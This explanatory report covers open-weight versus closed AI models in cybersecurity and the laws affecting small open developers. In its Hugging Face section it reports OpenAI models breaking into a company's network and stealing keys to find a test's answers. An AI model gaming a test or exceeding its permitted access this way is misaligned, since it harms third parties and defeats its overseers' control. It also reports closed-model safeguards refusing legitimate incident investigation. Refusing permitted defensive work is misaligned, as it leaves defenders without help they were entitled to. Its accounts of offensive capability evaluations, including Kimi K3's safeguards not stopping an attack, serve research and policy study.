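| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A model that called every function unsafe would also have scored three out of three on the flawed code. The original result is therefore much weaker evidence of gpt-oss-20b's ability than it first seemed. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is stronger because it was right every time, although six answers about one function are still a very small sample.

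If a model wrongly flags a third of a program's 3,000 sound functions, an engineer who needs half an hour to check each warning will spend 500 hours on false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower than in AISLE's test, because the test used repaired functions, which look a lot like flawed ones.

False reports tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can drop a doubtful lead and try the next, while a program's maintainers have to check every report that might be serious. Fort says a flood of false reports led curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, to stop paying people for finding flaws. Software can do some of the checking, for example by running the program and watching for a crash, but someone has to build that software first.

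### What the critics said

The main objection to AISLE's test was that AISLE had done the hardest part of the job for the models. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and AISLE gave the models only the few that mattered. In the OpenBSD test, it also told them which kind of behaviour to consider.

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, ran a test closer to real work. It asked several models, including the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for vulnerabilities, and gave them a set of tools and the files that contained the two flaws. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

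Semgrep's result weakens the claim that cheap models can do what Mythos did. But it doesn't show that closed models in general are better, because two of the best closed models of the time also failed. The result suggests that Mythos was a real advance and that small differences in the question can determine whether a model succeeds.

Fort had listed many of these limits himself. He calls the models' results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully independent search, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them. AISLE later built a system that found the FreeBSD flaw again using cheap models such as GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model. AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw that way.

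AISLE's commercial system has also found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. The company used a range of models for that work, including some of Anthropic's, so the total doesn't show what small open models can do.

Mythos has found many more flaws in some real projects than in others. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, reported that it found one minor flaw in curl, after other AI tools had found a dozen or more. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, 271 of which Mythos had found. Curl is a small program that people have checked unusually thoroughly, while a web browser is enormous. Cheap models may be enough for projects like curl, but defenders of software as complicated as Firefox would probably miss many flaws without a stronger model.

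In its test, AISLE asked the models to reason about how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but never had them build or run anything. Fort thinks that Mythos is furthest ahead in building working attacks, and that most defenders rarely need to build them. If he is right, models within some range of ability could be more useful for repairing software than for attacking it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

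The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' security skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones.

The evaluation used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, breaking weak encryption and working out what an unfamiliar program does. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight were meant for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

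AISI also told the models to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models when Anthropic released it.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stop because it loses track of a long task rather than because the next step is too difficult.

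Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured the lag in a different way, by combining many tests into one index.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Security skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
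| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Security skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI puts the general gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, refers to Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The lag seems to depend on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

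The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind since AISI's test, because the two organisations used different tasks. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest improvements AISI had seen.

Only defenders with access to the best closed models can use this lag to look for flaws early. A defender who uses only open models gets no head start, because attackers can download the same models on the same day.

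None of these figures describes small models. The open-weight models in AISI's comparison are far too large to run on a laptop, and a model that could run on one would presumably trail further behind.

### What the models cost to run

AISI found that the open-weight models were much cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability. It compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and of a 100-million-token run on the simulated network.

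| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| One network run | About $85 | About $46 | About $85 | $1.19 |

The first two models worked on one set of tasks and the last two on another, so the costs per task are comparable only within each pair. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

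With $1,000, a security team could run Opus 4.5 on the network 11 times or DeepSeek V4-Pro about 840 times. DeepSeek's low price helps defenders check a large body of code repeatedly. It helps criminals try many targets just as much, and they have less need for a reliable model.

### Kimi K3's one success in ten

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

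On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

Unreliable models may suit attackers better than defenders, at least against targets that don't notice failed attempts. A model that succeeded one time in ten would be useless to a defender who needed a dependable tool, but an attacker who tried it on 100 networks like The Last Ones could expect to get into about ten. Real networks often have staff and software watching for intruders, which The Last Ones lacks.

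The institutes also tested whether models could turn a known flaw into a working attack, a skill AISLE had left out. They used 41 flaws from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall scores, which include partial progress, of 76.2% for the American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

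This is the best evidence that open models can help defenders while being much less useful for the hardest kinds of attack. If a model as large as Kimi K3 can't take control of a modern browser, one that runs on a laptop very probably can't either. The comparison slightly overstates what closed models can do for ordinary customers, because the institutes switched off safeguards that those customers can't.

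The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so those answers would contain few examples of such help. Nobody has proved this. If it is true, a closed provider's filters may slow the spread of attack skills to open models, but only until someone trains an open model directly for security work.

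Z.AI soon staged its release of GLM-5.3 in a similar way, with a two-week delay in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Closed models have improved too. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with much stronger protection. They succeeded in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

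The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up made the first steps easier than intended. Even so, if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could be capable of the same attack in 2027. A company that until then had checked its systems only with models small enough to run on a laptop would be poorly prepared.

### The Hugging Face investigation

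Hugging Face's response to a July 2026 break-in is the clearest real case of an open-weight model helping defenders where closed ones did not. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents got into part of its network through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and access keys, and moved between internal systems over a weekend.

The company made the discovery through its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones. The investigators then wanted AI models to go through a record of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to reconstruct the sequence of the agents' actions and list every stolen key.

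Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading closed models through the providers' services. The intrusion records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. It adds that their safeguards treated analyzing an attack program the same as launching one.

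Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack records and stolen keys stayed on the company's systems throughout the analysis. The company advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

The attackers were also closed models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face's staff had stopped the activity and begun investigating it with open models before OpenAI's team contacted them. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which gave it an interest in telling this story, so confirmation from a company that competes with open models is valuable.

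The case is better evidence for public weights than for small models. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.AI's page for the model, lists it at 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion used for each token. According to noze, Hugging Face used a version compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Even that version takes up at least 372 GB, about four times what a single 96 GB processor can hold.

A reader asked under Hugging Face's post whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be good enough for organisations with less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 13.5 GB, so it fits on a good laptop. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, which many companies can afford but a typical volunteer project can't. Nobody reported trying the smaller model on a similar set of records.

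A small model could probably do part of the job, such as explaining single commands or picking out passwords from a short stretch of the record. Connecting an event on Saturday morning with another on Sunday night is harder, and a model that invented a connection could mislead investigators. An organisation could test a small model on the records of an incident its staff had already solved.

Closed providers could fix the refusals, for example by checking who the investigators are and relaxing the filters for them. But a company under attack can't wait for a provider to approve its application, and relaxed filters wouldn't help an organisation that isn't allowed to send its records to anyone else.

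### Small models trained for security work

Some companies train small models specially for security, which gives an organisation with modest hardware an alternative to a general model like Qwen. In 2025, Cisco published Foundation-Sec-8B, which it made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on security text. In Cisco's own tests, the model matched Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, on some questions about known flaws and threats.

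The 8B model needs about 16 GB of memory without compression. A hospital's security team could run it on one processor to label incoming reports by the type of flaw or to summarise an alert, without sending details of its network to a provider. Most of this work is repetitive, and a person can quickly correct a mistake. The work is also of little use to an attacker, who has no alerts to sort.

Routine sorting is therefore the most convincing defensive use for small models. But Cisco's tests measure knowledge of recorded flaws, and a model can classify a known flaw correctly without being able to find a new one. Foundation-Sec-8B also has the usual weakness of an adapted model, because it is built on Llama and Meta has not published Llama's training data.

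### Why the answer depends on the field

Security specialists can often fix a software flaw quickly once they know about it. After AISI's December test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Suppose a new open model lets an attacker and a software developer find the same flaw on the same day. The developer publishes a fix two days later, and the attacker needs five days to build a working attack. A customer who installs the fix immediately is never exposed to the attack, but one who installs updates every 30 days could be exposed for up to 27 days.

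A better model can shorten the two days the developer needs but does little about the 30 days. Hospitals and factories often put off updates because they can't stop their machines, and some old equipment no longer gets updates. Haigh advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, repair or monitor them properly. Open models probably help defenders most in organisations that already update quickly, and help attackers more than defenders where nobody does.

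Amodei expects attackers to benefit more in biology because it has nothing as quick as a software update. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, so a model that designed the vaccine in two minutes would have brought authorisation forward by less than two days.

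Z.AI's two-week delay would also affect the two fields very differently. Software companies with early access could find and repair some serious flaws in two weeks, but the delay would make almost no difference to a country that needed a new vaccine.

Fake sexual images are a different case because the people depicted have no flaw they can fix. Being able to run an image model at home doesn't protect them, but it gives abusers what they need to make the images. Small open models therefore clearly help abusers more, even if websites take the images down quickly.

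## How laws and threatened restrictions affect small open developers

Fake sexual images have led to some of the strictest legal limits on open models so far. Open developers have also long feared that lawmakers worried about a few powerful models will write rules that stop universities and volunteers from publishing harmless ones. Most laws and bills avoid this by applying their main duties only to developers with far more computing power or money than a small project has. The best-documented damage has been to a website that hosts image models, and it came from payment companies and the cost of complying with online safety law.

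### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Both sizes of Apertus qualify. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance* took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP each, so the rules would normally not apply to them.

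The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
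| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission doesn't accept licences that allow only research or that make the largest users apply for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence has the second restriction, so Llama probably doesn't qualify. A developer that charges for a model also loses the exemption. The Act's preamble treats some uses of personal data as payment, so Swiss AI's request for an email address from Apertus users could become a problem if it used the addresses for marketing.

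A developer can keep its training data secret and still qualify, as long as it publishes the summary. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. A fully open project can fill it in easily because its data is already public.

The copyright policy takes more work because developers have to respect website owners' machine-readable refusals. The Apertus team went further and removed older text from sites that had since refused.

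### How close Apertus is to the systemic-risk threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it.

Training Apertus 1.5 70B took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual compute formula. That is more than a quarter below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the model keeps the exemption. But the Act counts all the training a model has received, including later updates and the computation used to generate synthetic training text. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens, and three or four more updates of that size would probably take the 70B model past the threshold.

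At that point, Swiss AI would have to test the model for severe risks, report serious incidents and document much more of its work, although reaching the threshold would not itself make the model dangerous. It could avoid these duties by persuading the Commission that the presumption was wrong. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves, so the problem may never arise. But a public project that keeps improving one large model could lose its exemption without ever coming close to the most capable models.

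So far, the law has meant paperwork for the Apertus team but has not stopped a release. The model card links to a summary of the training data and a document prepared for the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the requirements of the AI Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the code makes allowance for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

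### A volunteer who fine-tunes Apertus

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. For Apertus 1.5 70B, that is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training on 5.7 trillion tokens. A volunteer who fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens would use less than a 500,000th of that compute.

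The volunteer therefore has no duties as a model provider. Even a modifier who exceeded the threshold would have to document only their changes to the model.

Many base models have no published compute figures. For those not thought to pose systemic risk, the guidelines instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP. Someone adapting an 8B model would need to train on about 700 billion tokens to reach even this lower threshold, far more than a hobbyist could manage.

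The volunteer could take on legal duties by turning the model into a finished product. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act even if it is free and open source, although the EU has postponed the duties for such programs until 2 December 2027. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their distribution and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Training the first Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $18 million at $3 an hour, so a €15 million fine would come close to the cost of training it again. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, and a university that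 made an honest mistake in its data summary could reasonably expect a much smaller fine, if any.

Models on the market before August 2025, such as BLOOM and Pythia, have until August 2027 to comply. The first Apertus came out in September 2025, so it got no extra time. No fine against a small open developer appears to be on record, though four months is too short to judge how strict the Commission will be.

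European regulation has already affected small developers indirectly. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, except as users of someone else's product. No law required this exclusion, but Meta had complained in 2024 about unpredictable European regulation, in a dispute largely about privacy law. Under the licence, a volunteer in France can't legally fine-tune Llama 4, although one across the border in Geneva can.

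### The fight over California's SB 1047

American open developers made their most detailed case against release rules in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes. It originally covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024.

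That performance test worried people who expected small models to keep improving, because a cheap model might eventually have met it. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible once strangers have copies. They had to consider the harm that modified versions might do, and they could face perjury charges for false statements about safety.

Wiener changed much of this. The final bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, over five times the estimated cost of Apertus 70B. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using compute above a set threshold, became responsible for the new version. The final bill also dropped the perjury provision.

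These changes spared small developers from direct duties, but the original developer could still be responsible for a version that someone else fine-tuned cheaply. Critics expected companies like Meta to respond by publishing fewer models, leaving small projects with fewer to adapt. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly warned that the bill could still harm open development.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size, and thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A law based on his reasoning could cover more small developers. Because of the veto, nobody found out whether Meta would really have published less.

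### Thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It relies mainly on disclosure, and New York and Illinois have used similar thresholds.

| | Training compute | Annual revenue for the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
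| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Similar, with most incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Similar, with independent audits |

Under California's SB 53, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold still has to report incidents and publish some information about each new model. Apertus 1.5 70B would need about 14 times as much training compute to reach the compute threshold. Fine-tuning someone else's very large model doesn't by itself put a developer over the threshold, because only the compute that the developer has used itself counts.

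These thresholds are more reliable at exempting small projects than at covering dangerous models. A start-up that made a model like gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI tested for severe risks before release, would probably be outside all three states' rules.

SB 53 also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. If California pays for it, the law could help university projects more than it burdens them.

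### Kimi K3 and the threat of a federal ban

The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, brought the dispute to Washington in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the model as approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The week Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese companies that distilled American models, Shepard and Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Beijing threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

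Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had weighed using the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology unless the supplier gets a licence. A year earlier, the administration had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

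The hosting rule could have done the most damage to small projects. Nobody can guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, so a cautious host might have removed all Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Many come from people with no connection to China, and it is unclear whether a host would have had to treat their versions as Chinese.

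American companies were already arguing about who would gain from restrictions. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including the Trump adviser David Sacks warn that rules presented as safety measures could protect the largest companies from competitors (regulatory capture). At the end of July, after Microsoft and other companies had published their letter and Amodei had rejected a ban, Nvidia's Jensen Huang went to Washington to argue for open models.

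The government did not impose the ban. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The lobbying may have helped, but the administration also had other reasons to hesitate, including a summit with President Xi in September.

### What the White House left out of its tests

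Reports differ on which open-weight models the White House exempted from the voluntary testing plan it presented to AI companies on 4 August.

News reports differ on which open-weight models are exempt from US tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* says officials exempted Chinese rivals' models. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report, describes a general exemption and gives Nvidia's and Meta's models as examples. Xinhua, citing American media, says the exemption covers American models.

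These accounts may all describe the same rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the plan covers only closed models, which would exclude all open-weight models, regardless of origin. It also reports that nothing in the plan restricts open models after release. The text is unpublished, so outsiders can't check this.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding open-weight models later. Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting asking for a permanent law on testing the most advanced American models.

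Some small developers worry about being left out. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) describes fears that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". A hospital buyer might well find a tested closed model easier to defend to the board than an untested Olmo. But Nolan does not report any lost contracts, and others told her that the exemption could help smaller companies catch up because they face fewer obstacles.

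### The bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would support open models instead of restricting them. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to using American open models and help remove them. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons with American ones, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

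That summary mentions no new duties for small developers. However, the bill supports only models that Americans develop and publish, so Apertus would get no support. An American volunteer's version of Qwen might not qualify either.

A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee, and no later vote appears to have taken place.

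The Great American AI Act is an older and much broader proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft in June, before the argument over Kimi K3. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its strictest duties apply to developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check every six months whether they were following the plans. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

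The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but would let them regulate how people use AI. That would protect small projects from stricter state laws, although current state laws already don't cover them.

Some of the draft's funding could help open projects. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists grants for maintainers of widely used open-source software and a permanent national programme to give researchers data and computing resources. Cybersecurity Dive adds that AI companies would have to give those maintainers access to advanced models that can find and repair flaws. The grants would go to maintainers of ordinary software, so a university training a language model would benefit mainly from the computing programme.

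In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher plan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The effect of the blocking power on small projects would depend on which models the final text covered.

### Where the bills stand after the November elections

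None of these proposals is law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for safety rules for the most advanced models, but the law firm thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

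Trahan and Obernolte's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, may also change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still pass stricter laws. Small developers would then depend on each state to keep its thresholds high.

Chinese models face a more immediate threat. In November, two Republican committee chairmen urged Congress to ban them from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure such as power networks. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says their investigation looked at Anysphere, which built its main coding model on a Moonshot model. Anysphere can probably afford to change its base model, but a volunteer group that had spent a year adapting Qwen for water companies might have to start again if the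 ban covered adapted versions.

The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). The Energy Department has already started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote such models. Hedlin wants the government to go much further by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

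### The Manhattan Institute's plan for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has another proposal for getting more open models from large American companies. It would protect the companies from competition law if they released open models on a schedule and each model passed an independent risk evaluation first.

The institute's main complaint is that American open releases are unpredictable. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Chinese models are also popular because of their licences. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases.

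The plan could greatly help small projects because most of them adapt other people's models. A team that knew a new American model was due in June could arrange its funding and computing time around that date. The team would have no duties under the plan, and the large company would pay for the evaluation. The plan could also give people who now build on Qwen an alternative before any ban on Chinese models.

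However, each release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals who want to copy the company's best work. The institute admits that few models may meet all these conditions. If evaluators kept finding dangerous abilities, the schedule would either slip or put pressure on them to pass a model that should fail. Companies could also decide that the legal protection isn't worth the requirements.

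Small projects would also remain dependent on large suppliers, and the scheduled releases need not include training data.

### Rules on abusive image tools

Lawmakers have been much more willing to restrict image tools, where the harm is well documented. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers fail to take reasonable measures to prevent such output. The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to banned systems.

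The ban is easy to apply to a volunteer who publishes a model for undressing people in photographs. The duty to take reasonable measures is harder to apply to a general image model, because users can remove its filters. Developers could leave sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, but many users disliked the result and stayed with the older version. The ban covers AI systems, so courts may also have to decide whether it applies to someone who publishes only a LoRA file.

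Fines for banned systems can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €200,000 would risk at most €14,000, a painful fine that it could probably survive.

Testing a model for this kind of abuse creates a different legal problem, because producing an illegal image is a crime even when a developer does it to check a safeguard. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests. A large company can apply for permission and train staff to do this, while a hobbyist is more likely to skip the test or rely on an organisation like the IWF.

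The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act places no duty on someone who publishes model weights, but a site where users share both models and pictures needs staff to handle the requests.

### How payment companies changed Civitai

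Outside pressure can quickly change a model-sharing site, as happened to Civitai in May 2025. That month, its card payment company stopped serving it because of its sexual content. Civitai also banned all models that imitate real people, citing new laws and the conditions of possible payment partners. Hawkins and colleagues had counted tens of thousands of these celebrity models.

The ban went much further than the law required. It removed nonsexual likenesses, and the people who had made them lost their audience on the site. It also made such models much harder for casual users to find, which years of complaints had failed to do.

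In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under vague names that made them harder to recognise.

Civitai also blocked British users that month, saying it could not bear the legal risk and cost of complying with the UK's Online Safety Act. People in Britain who used the site for landscapes or cartoon characters lost access along with everyone else. This is the clearest case of regulation cutting harmless users off from a major source of community-built models.

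Payment companies have much more power over a site funded by subscriptions than over projects like Apertus and Olmo, which public institutions and donors pay for. A subscription site also can't appeal to a court or a legislature when a card company changes its rules.

### Documented harms and likely exemptions

The record contains no clear case of a law forcing a university, non-profit or volunteer group to cancel a harmless language model, though some cases may have gone unnoticed because such cancellations would be hard to see. Civitai's losses are well documented, but they resulted from a serious abuse problem at a business, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a site for text models. The documented burden on Apertus is some paperwork and the removal of text whose owners objected.

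Four possible effects on small developers are still predictions: ruinous audits, lawsuits over other people's fine-tuning, a customer preference for government-tested models, and the mass removal of Qwen versions from hosting sites. Lawmakers could easily cause the removals by accident, because a single badly written definition of a "Chinese model" could cover thousands of small American and European projects.

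| Law or proposal | Effect on a small open project |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Exempts it from most duties, but not those on copyright and the data summary |
| California, New York and Illinois | Too little compute and revenue to be covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Too little revenue for the strictest duties |
| White House testing plan | Leaves out open models for now |
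| Amodei's mandatory testing | Would exempt less capable models |
| Manhattan Institute's plan | Places duties only on large companies that want legal protection |
| EU ban on abusive image tools | No exemption for open models |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Could affect projects that adapt them |

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would likewise limit mandatory reviews to the most advanced models, defined by both training volume and capability. A project can work out its training compute in minutes, but proving that a model lacks dangerous abilities may require experts. For a volunteer group, the safest exemption would presume a lightly trained model harmless unless a regulator has evidence otherwise. The regulator would then have to find the occasional dangerous small model, preferably before its weights were public.
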